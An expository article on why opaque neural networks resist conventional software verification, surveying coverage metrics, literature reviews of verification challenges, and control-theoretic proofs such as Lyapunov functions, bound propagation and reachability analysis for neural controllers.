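# Opacity in the verification of machine-learning systems, and the control-theoretic, probabilistic and process-based methods for handling it

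## What does verification require, and what does a learned model take away?

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Engineers verify railway signals, pacemakers and flight software, and where a failure could kill people, a regulator or independent assessor often wants to see the evidence before the system goes into use. For ordinary software, much of that evidence comes from people reading the design and the code and checking both against the requirements. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters that a training procedure has fitted to data. Anyone with the file can print those parameters, but reading them does not explain why the model acts as it does. Engineers call this opacity, or say that the model is a "black box".

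### Verification, validation, testing and proof

NASA's handbook for systems engineers describes product verification as proof that an end product conforms to its requirements. Validation shows that the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real use. In a presentation to systems engineers, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) described it as checking whether the product satisfies the customer's needs when representative operators run it in a representative environment. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", a formulation that the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. An emergency brake that stops for every parked car, as its requirements demand, passes verification, but it fails validation if those requirements omit cyclists.

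Machine-learning engineers use the word "validation" differently, which causes much confusion. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) explains that "model validation" in machine learning means repeatedly scoring a model during training so that its developers can adjust the training algorithm. A good score in this process does not show that the model suits its users.

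The two main ways to verify behaviour are testing and formal proof. In testing, engineers run the system on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the requirements. They test a learned model on data kept apart from its training data, since a model can do well on examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. Test results cover only the inputs tried, so any claim about other inputs needs a further argument. In formal proof, engineers write the requirement as a mathematical property and show that it holds for every input in a stated set, either by mathematical argument or by model checking, in which a program searches the system's possible states. Proof gives the stronger result, but only for requirements precise enough to write as formulas.

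### How safety standards rely on readable code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. A safety assessment assigns the software one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives, 43 of which concern verification, apply. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined which of the standard's objectives a neural network could meet.

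Much of the scheme depends on traceability. Developers link each requirement to the more detailed requirements beneath it, then to the source code and the tests. The links must work in both directions, so that developers can confirm that every requirement has been implemented and find any functions that nobody asked for. Reviewers check the material at each stage for accuracy and consistency. Coverage then measures whether the tests exercise every requirement, and whether those same tests exercise the whole structure of the code. *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review by Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), notes that the automotive standard ISO 26262 also calls for code inspections and structural coverage.

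An invented rule for automatic braking shows what these checks achieve:

`if (gap < 20 or closing_speed > 15) and not override: brake()`

Suppose a hand-written braking program has three requirements: brake for an obstacle nearer than 20 metres, brake for one closing faster than 15 metres per second, and never brake against the driver's override. A reviewer can match each condition in the code to the requirement behind it. If the programmer typed "greater than" instead of "less than", the reviewer can find the mistake by reading the code.

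The weakest structural measure is statement coverage, the share of statements that at least one test executes. The strictest in common use is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which NASA's software handbook lists as a feature of safety standards for aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and spacecraft. It requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, work through a decision with the same logical shape as the braking rule, and their four tests carry over:

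| Test | Nearer than 20 m | Closing faster than 15 m/s | No override | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 make each condition, and the decision, true once and false once. But all three conditions change between them, so a tester could not tell which one changed the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in distance, and the braking decision changes, so this pair isolates the effect of distance. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for the closing speed, and tests 1 and 4 for the override.

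A gap in coverage is often more useful than full coverage. Suppose the programmer added a line that turns the brake off above 130 km/h, for a day on the test track, and forgot to delete it. No requirement mentions 130 km/h, so no requirements-based test goes that fast, and the line never runs during testing. The coverage report lists it, and somebody asks what it is for. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists exposing unintended functions as one of the purposes of structural coverage, along with finding code that can never run.

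### What changes when training sets the behaviour

A neural network is a large formula made of small repeated parts called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function, often a smooth S-shaped curve such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training starts with weights that give poor answers. An algorithm compares the network's output on each example with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find which way to adjust each weight, and repeats this until the error is small, so no person chooses the final values. In 2019, Borg and colleagues were already describing networks with hundreds of millions of weights.

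Some networks stop learning before they go into use. Wilkinson and colleagues describe research on an aircraft fuel gauge that uses such a network. Tank shapes and sensor quirks made a formula for the fuel level impractical, so engineers trained a network on data from a detailed simulation and then froze its weights. The gauge's software could then carry out a fixed calculation. The engineers also devised a mathematical check that the network's output could not change sharply between the points they had tested. Other networks continue to adjust their weights in operation, for instance to keep an aircraft stable after wing damage.

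Now replace the braking rule with a small frozen network. Its inputs are the gap $x_1$, the closing speed $x_2$ and the override $x_3$, and its output $y$ is a braking force between 0 and 1:

$$h_j = \tanh(b_j + w_{j1}x_1 + w_{j2}x_2 + w_{j3}x_3), \qquad y = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_j v_j h_j\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is another S-shaped curve, and $b$, $w$, $c$ and $v$ are the numbers set by training. The code that computes this multiplies, adds and looks up values on a curve. Its only branches are the loop-counter checks, and any input takes those both ways. One test therefore executes every statement, and the coverage report shows 100 per cent, as it would for a network with random weights.

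*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems it tested, a single randomly chosen input gave full code coverage. In one case, a network from the chip maker Nvidia's self-driving platform correctly steered left when given a road image, but steered right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy. A tester relying on code coverage would have had no reason to try the second image.

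Many modern networks use a different activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A programmer could write this as an "if" statement, but testing both of its branches does very little to verify the network. Every neuron uses the same line of code, so one input that leaves some neurons positive and others negative covers both branches. Testing every combination across neurons is infeasible because 100 such neurons have up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, about $10^{30}$.

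Researchers have tried to repair the measure by counting neurons instead of statements. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a threshold. The single inputs that covered all of the code activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons, but high neuron coverage is still easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100 per cent. Sun and colleagues designed stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC. One of them requires a pair of inputs between which a single neuron switches sign, the rest of its layer does not, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result. Tests built this way find errors, so they are worth running, but they are less informative than MC/DC about how complete the testing is, because a neuron's sign does not come from a requirement.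 Each condition in the braking rule did, so exercising it gave the tester information about that requirement. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also cites an earlier finding that retraining networks on inputs that raised coverage did not make them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input meant to cause an error.

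Code review fails because the model's behaviour is in its weights. A reviewer can confirm that the program multiplies matrices correctly, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map the weights to particular functions of the model. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that meet it. They can therefore show that the model handles single examples correctly, but not that it does so in general.

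How much this matters in practice depends on the level. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a frozen network can meet every objective for Level D, the lowest level with any real safety effect. Their argument is sound, but the network passes largely because the problematic objectives do not apply at that level, so nobody has to examine its internals. Those objectives include ones on detailed requirements, which the network would fail, and ones on structural coverage, which it would meet without showing much.

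### Four meanings of "black box"

People use the phrase for four different conditions, and each obstructs a different part of the work.

Some suppliers keep a model's weights secret, so customers can only send inputs and receive outputs. They can still run ordinary tests, but they cannot review the code, measure structural coverage or compute a proof from the weights. They also cannot use the search method of Pei and colleagues, which uses the weights to calculate how to alter an input so that errors appear. The remedy is legal or commercial, because the supplier can provide the weights.

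Engineers who have the model file still face opacity in the strict sense, which means that people cannot predict or explain the model's behaviour by inspecting it. Opacity prevents design review and the tracing of requirements to parts of the model. It does not prevent testing or, less obviously, formal proof. A proof about the network's arithmetic requires the weights, but nobody has to understand them.

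A separate problem is the lack of a written requirement. Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which is usually why the developers turned to machine learning. Ashmore and colleagues observe that the training data then encode the requirements. Without written requirements, engineers cannot trace behaviour back to them, judge whether the tests cover them, or state a formula to prove. A perfectly transparent model would have the same problem. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists "specifiability" as a separate challenge from explainability and verifiability.

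Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe one way to handle this problem in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Their network finds and reads airport signs in camera images, and they treated its datasets as the high-level software requirements. They then wrote ordinary requirements for the data, which call for images from three named airports, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at set times of day, from 10 to 16 metres away. Tags link each image to the conditions it satisfies. To reach Level C, one step stricter than D, they ran two networks of different design side by side, trained on images from two different flight simulators. A conventional monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if the boxes they draw around it overlap by less than 32 per cent of their combined area. A reviewer can therefore check the data and the monitor, but the networks are no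 easier to interpret, and a real sign that looks unlike those in either simulator could still fool both networks.

The last condition is behaviour that changes with further learning. A test result then describes weights that the system may no longer have. Wilkinson and colleagues add two difficulties. The weights can take infinitely many values, so no review or set of tests can show that the system meets its requirements under all of them. Testers also may not know what output to expect, because the right answer depends on what the system has learned so far. Being able to read the weights at the time of a test would not help much with either difficulty. Both Delseny and colleagues and the 2022 analysis of DO-178C deal only with models that finish learning before use. Standards bodies have been drafting rules for machine learning in aviation since 2019 and still have many questions to settle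 even for those models.

Engineers who cannot verify a model by reading its design can use three families of methods instead. With control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, they prove that the model and the machine it controls will together stay within stated limits. With probabilistic methods, they calculate how often the model is likely to fail from a sample of its inputs and outputs. With process-based methods, they examine records of how people built the model, including where the data came from, how the training went and who checked the results.

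## Is opacity the verification challenge reported most often?

Opacity is probably not the challenge reported most often, although papers on verifying learned models often open with it. When Borg and colleagues counted the challenges named in the literature, opacity came near the bottom. It came top on a different measure, how often proposed solutions try to deal with each challenge. Readers can easily confuse the two results, partly because the article uses the word "addressed" for both.

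### Most mentioned and most addressed

Borg and colleagues did this work for a Swedish research project on car safety whose partners included Volvo. They started with 14 papers, picked to cover a range of authors and fields. They then added relevant papers that these 14 cited and later papers that cited them, and repeated the process for four rounds in total. This method, called snowballing, suits a young field whose researchers have not settled on common terms. Its weakness, which Borg and colleagues acknowledge, is that starting with a different 14 papers could have led to a different collection.

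The team selected 64 papers, although the printed list appears to include four of them twice. Of the 64, 29 date from 2002 to 2007 and mostly concern neural networks in flight controls, and 25 date from 2013 to 2016 and mostly concern cars. Two existing schemes for sorting the papers did not fit, so the team created its own categories based on what the papers contained. The team calls the problem of opacity "transparency".

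| Challenge | What it covers | Distinct challenges | Papers naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | Too many possible inputs | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness | Working with invalid inputs or in difficult conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Requirements specification | Stating what the learned behaviour should be | 3 | 2 |
| Test specification | Designing tests, for example when outputs vary between runs | 3 | 3 |
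| Systems engineering | Combining learned and conventional components | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | The black-box nature of the model | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial attacks | Deliberate attempts to cause errors | 1 | 1 |

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about $10^{1888}$ forms, which illustrates state-space explosion. Testing could cover only a negligible share of them, and a car's camera produces far larger images.

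The gap between six and two rests on thin evidence, since all 21 challenges come from just eight of the 64 papers. If we count papers instead of distinct challenges, robustness ties with state-space explosion. The coding also contains at least one oddity. Borg and colleagues say that a US Air Force report on autonomous systems names four lasting problems, the first of which is state-space explosion, yet their table lists the report under transparency and not under state-space explosion. The only other entry under transparency is a NASA report from 2004. It is reasonable to conclude that few of these papers named opacity as a challenge, but with numbers this small, the exact ranking could change if someone else sorted the challenges.

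The solutions fell into five categories:

| Solution | What it involves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Proving mathematically that a specification holds | 8 |
| Control theory | Verifying learned behaviour with the theory of automatic control | 7 |
| Probabilistic methods | Statistical approaches such as confidence intervals | 7 |
| Test case design | Finding or generating effective tests | 5 |
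| Process guidelines | Guiding work such as data collection and testing | 4 |

Borg and colleagues then drew a figure linking each kind of solution to the challenges it addresses, with wider bands for more instances. Transparency had the most instances, followed by state-space explosion. The text gives this order but no totals, so readers can't tell from it how large the lead was.

None of the five categories consists of methods for explaining a model, so the proposals that "addressed" transparency were mostly ways of gathering evidence about a model that stays opaque. Borg and colleagues found no solutions for requirements specification or systems engineering, which they interpret as a research gap. Their selection rules may explain part of this gap, since they excluded papers mainly about requirements or software architecture.

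The article's summaries disagree about which challenges are reported most often. The results section says that papers most often mention state-space explosion and robustness, and a later discussion repeats this but replaces "mentioned" with "addressed". The summary table says that academia most often addresses state-space explosion and the lack of transparency. The counts support only the claim that opacity attracted the most proposed solutions, though someone who read only the table could reasonably conclude that it was among the most reported challenges.

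### What practitioners thought in 2017

In July and August 2017, the same team asked people who work on safety-critical systems to rate these challenges and solutions. Forty-nine replied, 20 of them from the car industry and 14 from aerospace. The team recruited them through its own network and LinkedIn groups, so they are not a representative sample. None claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and eight said they knew nothing about it.

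Of the 42 people who rated robustness, 29 (69 per cent) called it extremely important. In a preprint of the article, Borg and colleagues give it a median of five out of five, against four for every other challenge, including transparency. But in workshops that the project held with car engineers, "robust" usually came to mean "something you can trust". Some respondents who rated robustness highly may therefore have been thinking of trustworthiness in general, and an engineer could distrust a model because it is opaque.

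The respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising solution, with 18 calling them extremely promising. They rated probabilistic methods lowest and process guidelines second lowest, even though engineers use both to work around opacity. Control theory, the third family of methods used for this purpose, scored higher, but 13 respondents gave it no rating, more than for any other item. Many of them may not have known it.

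Ratings of transparency and state-space explosion had a rank correlation of 0.91, meaning that people who considered one important nearly always considered the other important too. Borg and colleagues think this suggests that the two problems are closely connected in large networks. It could also mean that respondents had trouble telling them apart. Eleven people did not rate transparency and 12 did not rate state-space explosion, compared with seven who did not rate robustness. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate both problems as more important, so non-experts may underrate them.

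The survey also asked for comments on the finding that few papers name transparency as a challenge but many solutions address it. Of the sixteen people who replied, eight said they had not expected this, seven agreed with it, and one did neither. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of those who agreed also argued that state-space explosion was the most pressing problem, which is a different claim. Other respondents named robustness, requirements or unreliable sensor data as more important.

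### What other reviews counted

Four other reviews help to check the result, although each counted something different. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) sorted methods by their main contribution. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) sorted research that could help with certification, mainly in transport. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues) combined interview and survey studies of practitioners. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, February 2026) reviewed research that applies mathematical guarantees to learned models.

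| Review | Material | What it counted | What came first | Where opacity came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | 64 papers | Challenges and solutions | State-space explosion, among challenges | Joint fifth of seven challenges, but most addressed |
| Zhang and Li | 83 papers, 2011–2018 | Methods | Interpretability, 31 of the 79 sorted | First |
| Tambon and colleagues | 217 papers, 2015–2020 | Research topics | Robustness and verification | Below the top two |
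| Nahar and colleagues | 50 studies of more than 4,758 practitioners | Studies reporting each challenge | Among technical challenges, testing without specifications and poor tooling, 19 studies each | Inside other challenges |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 46 studies, 2020 to mid-2025 | Formal methods and their gaps | Scaling up to large models, a gap they describe without counting | Outside the review's scope |

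Opacity appears to have its clearest lead in Zhang and Li's count of solutions. Of the 79 papers they sorted, 31 covered methods for making networks interpretable, compared with 17 for robustness, 13 for safety properties, 11 for tolerance of hardware and software failures, and 7 for test completeness. These figures agree with the "most addressed" result but don't show how often anyone named opacity as a problem.

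Zhang and Li also doubt that much of this interpretability work helps with safety. They judge methods that explain a single prediction or display a network's internal layers "not meaningful for safety assurance", and their table puts 25 of the 31 papers in those two groups. The other six try to make a network's overall logic understandable, for instance by training a decision tree to imitate the network. If we counted only those six, interpretability would drop from first place to last. Zhang and Li still call interpretability a crucial need, so their complaint is about the available methods.

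Zhang and Li therefore agree with Borg and colleagues that opacity attracts the most solutions, but the two reviews describe very different work. Most of the papers Zhang and Li reviewed try to reduce opacity by explaining something about the model. The proposals in Borg and colleagues' review mostly accept opacity and look for evidence elsewhere. Combining the two results would overstate the agreement between them.

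Tambon and colleagues included "black box" in their search terms, which should have favoured papers on opacity. Even so, robustness and verification were the most studied topics. Only 14 of the 217 papers they reviewed proposed a way to certify a learned model as a whole.

The review by Nahar and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of what people report, because it collects difficulties that practitioners described themselves. In 19 of the 50 studies, practitioners said that testing and debugging were hard because they had no specification to test against. They could not say how many mistakes, or what kinds, were acceptable. In 17 studies, they struggled to turn a business goal into a measurable target for the model. Both difficulties come from missing requirements rather than opacity. Low interpretability has no separate heading among the technical challenges, but it appears under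 several of them.

This evidence is limited because most of the products were not safety-critical, and the review left out difficulties specific to data scientists' modelling work, where complaints about opacity might be common. Nahar and colleagues also warn that a challenge may have been present even if a study did not mention it.

Even so, the emphasis on requirements fits with other findings. Borg and colleagues discuss a NASA report on certifying adaptive systems that lists four concerns, including transparent design, and treats writing a complete set of requirements as the hardest. Borg and colleagues' own figure links no solutions to requirements. Zhang and Li found no study that showed how a network's design could cover all of its safety requirements. Missing specifications are therefore a better example than opacity of a problem that people often report and researchers neglect.

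Newcomb and Ochoa cannot rank opacity because they excluded research on explainability. Their main finding is that proof methods still work mostly on small and medium-sized networks. They also summarize why researchers in many of the studies consider ordinary testing inadequate, with individual reasons for 13 studies. By a rough count, ten of these concern the limits of testing or simulation, for example that no test set can cover every input or prove that errors are absent. The other three involve opacity, such as the difficulty of checking a network by inspection. This pattern resembles the older counts of challenges, although Newcomb and Ochoa were not looking for opacity.

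The reviewers disagree partly because they drew their categories differently. Borg and colleagues separate adversarial attacks from robustness, while Zhang and Li, like Tambon and colleagues, put them together. Merging them in the review by Borg and colleagues would raise robustness from four challenges to five, just behind state-space explosion. Zhang and Li also gave each paper a single category even when it covered several themes.

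A larger problem is that the number of papers on a topic measures research activity, which may have little to do with how serious a problem is. Tambon and colleagues found that experiments relied heavily on standard image collections, such as handwritten digits and small colour photographs, because they are easy to use and interpret. Only about a fifth of the datasets related directly to cars or aircraft. Researchers may write many papers on a problem they can study with such images, whether or not it delays real projects, and very few on one with no obvious method of study, such as writing requirements for a driving system. These literatures also contain little about large language models, which Newcomb and Ochoa still list as a subject for future work.

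### Why opacity might attract so many solutions

One possible explanation is that opacity makes other problems harder to diagnose. Suppose a car's camera system fails to detect a deer at dusk. The training images may have included too few animals in poor light, glare may have spoiled the picture, or the requirements may have omitted dusk. The network may even have detected the deer, and another component may have discarded the result. Because the network has no readable code to step through, an engineer has to test each possibility from the outside.

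When opacity slows an engineer's search for the cause of a failure, the engineer will probably still attribute the failure to the data, the requirements or robustness. Opacity does not appear in the engineer's report, so it would not be counted as a challenge. A researcher who wanted to help with all of these kinds of failure might still decide to work on opacity.

Opacity could have a similar connection with state-space explosion. The hand-written braking rule in the previous section has a vast number of possible inputs, as a network does, but a tester who reads the rule can see that it treats every gap below 20 metres alike, so a few tests can stand for a great many cases. A tester cannot tell from a network's weights which inputs it treats alike, so opacity takes away the usual way of reducing the number of cases to test.

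Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Tambon and colleagues value interpretability partly because it lets engineers trace an error to its root cause. In the studies that Nahar and colleagues collected, practitioners struggled to explain why errors occurred when individual models were difficult to interpret. In the 2017 survey, a railway tester expected traceability to be critical when investigating the causes of failures. A car researcher linked opacity to state-space explosion, commenting that the huge input space prevents rigorous testing and also makes the lack of transparency a problem.

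It remains a hypothesis, and it does not explain the data from Borg and colleagues very well. A proof that an aircraft will stay within certain limits does not help explain why its network made a mistake. A simpler explanation for such proposals is that opacity rules out the usual design review, so any replacement for the review counts as a response to opacity. Interpretability may have come first in Zhang and Li's count partly because it was already a popular subject in machine learning generally. Their database search produced only 27 of the 83 papers, and they found the other 56 by following references. Of the 83, 59 were not tied to a particular application such as cars or aircraft.

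A better test than counting more papers in the same way would be to give engineers a set of real failures and record how long they take to find each cause, with and without tools for inspecting the model. If opacity mainly hinders diagnosis, the tools should save time across many kinds of failure, including those the engineers eventually blame on data or requirements.

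## How can control theory bound a controller that nobody can explain?

Control theory treats a controller as one part of a loop. The controller reads the state of a physical system, which engineers call the plant, and sends it a command. The command changes the state, and the cycle repeats. Most safety requirements concern the plant, such as that an aircraft stays level or a car keeps its distance. An engineer can often prove such a requirement for the whole loop using only limits on the controller's output, for example that it always steers back towards the lane, neither too weakly nor too hard. The proof holds as long as each command stays within those limits, even though nobody may be able to reconstruct why a neural network chose it.

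Newcomb and Ochoa describe a method by Zhou and Tripakis that makes this division explicit. One program proves a statement about the network, and another proves a statement about its surroundings. Together, they imply that the system stays safe for an unlimited time.

### A quantity that always falls

A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction and ends up at the bottom. We can be sure of this without calculating its path, because its energy is lowest at the bottom and drains away everywhere else. A Lyapunov function extends this reasoning to systems with no obvious equivalent of the marble's energy. It gives each state $x$ a number $V(x)$, which measures how far the system is from where it should be.

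Digital controllers act in steps. Let $\pi(x)$ be the network's command in state $x$, let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows a command $u$, and let zero be the desired state. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give conditions which, for a fixed controller, become:

$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and } \ V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)-V(x)<0 \ \text{ for all } x\neq 0$$

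If $V$ and the system are continuous and these conditions hold throughout a suitable region, the system settles at zero. Proving that $V$ falls at every step takes most of the work.

Suppose a machine's error $x$ grows by 20 per cent per step when left alone, and a network chooses a correction $u$, so that the next error is $1.2x+u$. Let $V(x)=x^2$. If somebody has proved that $u$ lies between $-0.9x$ and $-0.5x$ for every nonzero $x$, then the next error lies between $0.3x$ and $0.7x$, and $V$ falls to at most 49 per cent of its previous value at each step. After ten steps, less than 3 per cent of the original error remains.

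These limits are stricter than the proof needs, since $V$ would fall for any output between $-2.2x$ and $-0.2x$. The proof also tolerates some error in the factor of 1.2. With the same limits on the output, $V$ still falls if the true factor is 1.4. If it is 1.6, perhaps because the machine carries a heavier load than the engineers assumed, the next state can be $1.1x$, so the proof no longer guarantees stability. The machine may still be stable, because the network may be choosing $-0.9x$, which would bring the state to $0.7x$.

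An engineer's proof that $V$ falls usually covers only a limited region, and a system can leave that region even while $V$ is falling. The state of a pendulum, for instance, consists of its angle and its speed. If the proof covers a square of angles and speeds, a fast pendulum near the edge may be outside the square one step later. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the lowest value of $V$ among the states outside the square that the system could reach in one step from inside it. A pendulum that starts inside the square with a lower value can't leave, because $V$ would have to rise. These starting states form a certified region of attraction, which is often much smaller than the square.

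### Computing limits from weights nobody understands

The limits in the example must hold for every state in the region, and no amount of testing can show that they do. Training cannot show it either, because even training that actively searches for bad cases checks the conditions only at separate points, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains. The proof needs a sound bound, which is a computed range certain to contain every output the network can give for a stated set of inputs.

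A network only multiplies, adds and applies activation functions, and a program can do all of this with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a neuron that computes $2x_1-3x_2+1$, where $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. The smallest possible result is $-5$ and the largest is 3. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. For a whole layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, the program tracks the centre $c$ and half-width $r$ of each range:

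$$\hat c = Wc+b, \qquad \hat r = |W|\,r$$

It then applies the ReLU to both ends of each range, passes the results to the next layer, and continues to the output.

The resulting range can be much too wide. For example, a network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x+1)-\text{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 always outputs exactly 1. Interval arithmetic gives $[1,2]$ for the first term and $[0,1]$ for the second, and subtracting them gives $[0,2]$. The output could only be 0 or 2 if $x$ were 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic includes these values because it keeps each neuron's range but not the fact that both neurons receive the same $x$.

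A range that is too wide still includes any dangerous output the network can produce, but it can make a proof fail. If a program could show only that the network's output in the earlier example lies between $-0.9x$ and $-0.1x$, the calculated next state could be as large as $1.1x$, and the proof would fail even though the network works.

Splitting the interval from 0 to 1 in half tightens the calculated bounds to $[0.5,1.5]$ on each half, and splitting it into ten pieces tightens them to $[0.9,1.1]$ on each piece. Linear bound propagation also tightens the bounds, by keeping $x$ as a symbol for as long as possible. Both neurons are switched on throughout this interval, so the program subtracts $x$ from $x+1$ and gets exactly 1. When a neuron switches on partway through a range, the program encloses its bent graph between two straight lines and loses a little precision.

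A solver can also find exact answers by representing each undecided neuron with a yes-or-no variable and considering both cases, but in the worst case every such neuron doubles the work. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The best tools combine all these techniques. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in their review *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, report proofs for networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs, but those proofs cover a network on its own, without a plant.

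A proof covers only the weights used in the calculation. Engineers often round weights so that a network fits on a small chip, and faults in memory can flip individual bits. Newcomb and Ochoa describe one method that proves a limit on how far a rounded network's outputs can differ from the original's, and another that flips bits in the stored weights and checks which safety properties fail.

### Lyapunov functions for neural controllers

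The square of the error rarely works as a Lyapunov function for a complicated machine, so researchers often train another network to serve as $V$. A verifier then searches for states in which $V$ fails to fall. Researchers add any it finds to the training data and repeat the cycle until the verifier proves that none remain. The proof holds even if both the controller and the Lyapunov function are opaque.

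Ledesma Martin and Pauli did this for an upright pendulum and for a vehicle following a circular path. Each system has two state variables, and each controller has 177 parameters. Training both networks from random weights often fails, so they first taught the controller to imitate a conventional one. They compared five network designs for $V$ against a simple quadratic formula, running each five times with a 15-minute limit. Successful runs took one to six minutes on average, and one design failed in one of its five pendulum runs.

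Using a network for $V$ did not always help. On the pendulum, the best network design certified a region about 2.5 times as large, on average, as the quadratic formula did. On the vehicle, the quadratic formula certified a region 2.3 times as large as the best network did. The proofs leave out a small area around the desired state, where the fall in $V$ becomes too slight to check numerically, so they show that the pendulum gets close to upright but not that it comes to rest there.

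Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) attempted larger systems in *Hyperlyve*. A Lyapunov function made of ReLUs has a surface of flat facets, like a cut gemstone. Their program lists every facet and checks each separately. To show that $V$ is positive on a facet, it only has to check the corners. Because the slope is constant across each facet, the program then only has to prove that the system always moves downhill there. It leaves a small area around the desired state unchecked, about a millionth of a unit in each direction, which is far smaller than the area rival tools leave out.

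The hardest case was a robot arm with two joints and four state variables, controlled by a network with four layers of 64 neurons. The program took 53 minutes to find a Lyapunov function with 3,010 facets and prove it valid. Two rival tools reached their one-hour limit, and the third certified either an extremely small region or nothing. The comparison is inexact because Yarbrough and colleagues check the conditions throughout a chosen box, while two of the rivals certify a region of attraction. An arm that starts near the edge of the box might still leave it. The box is also small, allowing each joint to move 22.5 degrees either way.

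The same program handled a system with ten state variables in 77 seconds, but that system was an epidemic model with no neural controller. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. One state that violates the Lyapunov conditions is enough to show that a function is invalid, but no known method can always confirm a valid one quickly. Faster programs will make more of these proofs possible, but some networks will probably remain too hard to verify.

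### Following the system through many steps

Engineers use reachability analysis for requirements with a deadline or a forbidden zone, such as "no collision in the next five seconds". They start with the set of all possible initial states, compute a set certain to contain every state reachable one step later, and repeat. If none of the sets touches the forbidden zone, the requirement holds for the period covered. A proof based on a Lyapunov function has no such time limit, but engineers have to find a suitable function first.

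Loose bounds do more damage here because the looseness builds up with each step. If the machine whose next state is $1.2x+u$ starts anywhere between 1 and 2, its true state after two steps is between 0.09 and 0.98. A program that computes the ranges of $1.2x$ and $u$ separately and adds them gets $[-0.6,1.9]$ after one step and $[-2.43,2.82]$ after two. The true state is moving toward zero, but the computed set is more than five times as wide as at the start. Better tools avoid much of this growth by keeping track of how the command $u$ depends on the state $x$.

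Since 2019, teams have compared such tools in a yearly friendly competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the round published in July 2026, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The table shows some of the results for three of them:

| Task | State variables | Controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
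| Bring a quadrotor drone to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Undecided |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| The same, with training for robustness | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | Undecided | No result given | Undecided |

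The fourth tool, immrax, proved the car task in 0.12 seconds and the robot task for the robustly trained network in 33 seconds. It models the controller as reacting continuously, while the other tools model it as updating at fixed intervals.

The drone has three times as many state variables as the spacecraft, yet only the drone task has a proof, so the number of variables does not explain these results by itself. In the docking task, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this curved limit. Simulated flights looked stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed "explodes over time". JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

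The robot task suggests that developers can make a network easier to verify without making it easier to understand. Its two controllers have the same structure, but one was trained using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed about two seconds for that controller and nearly seven minutes for the other.

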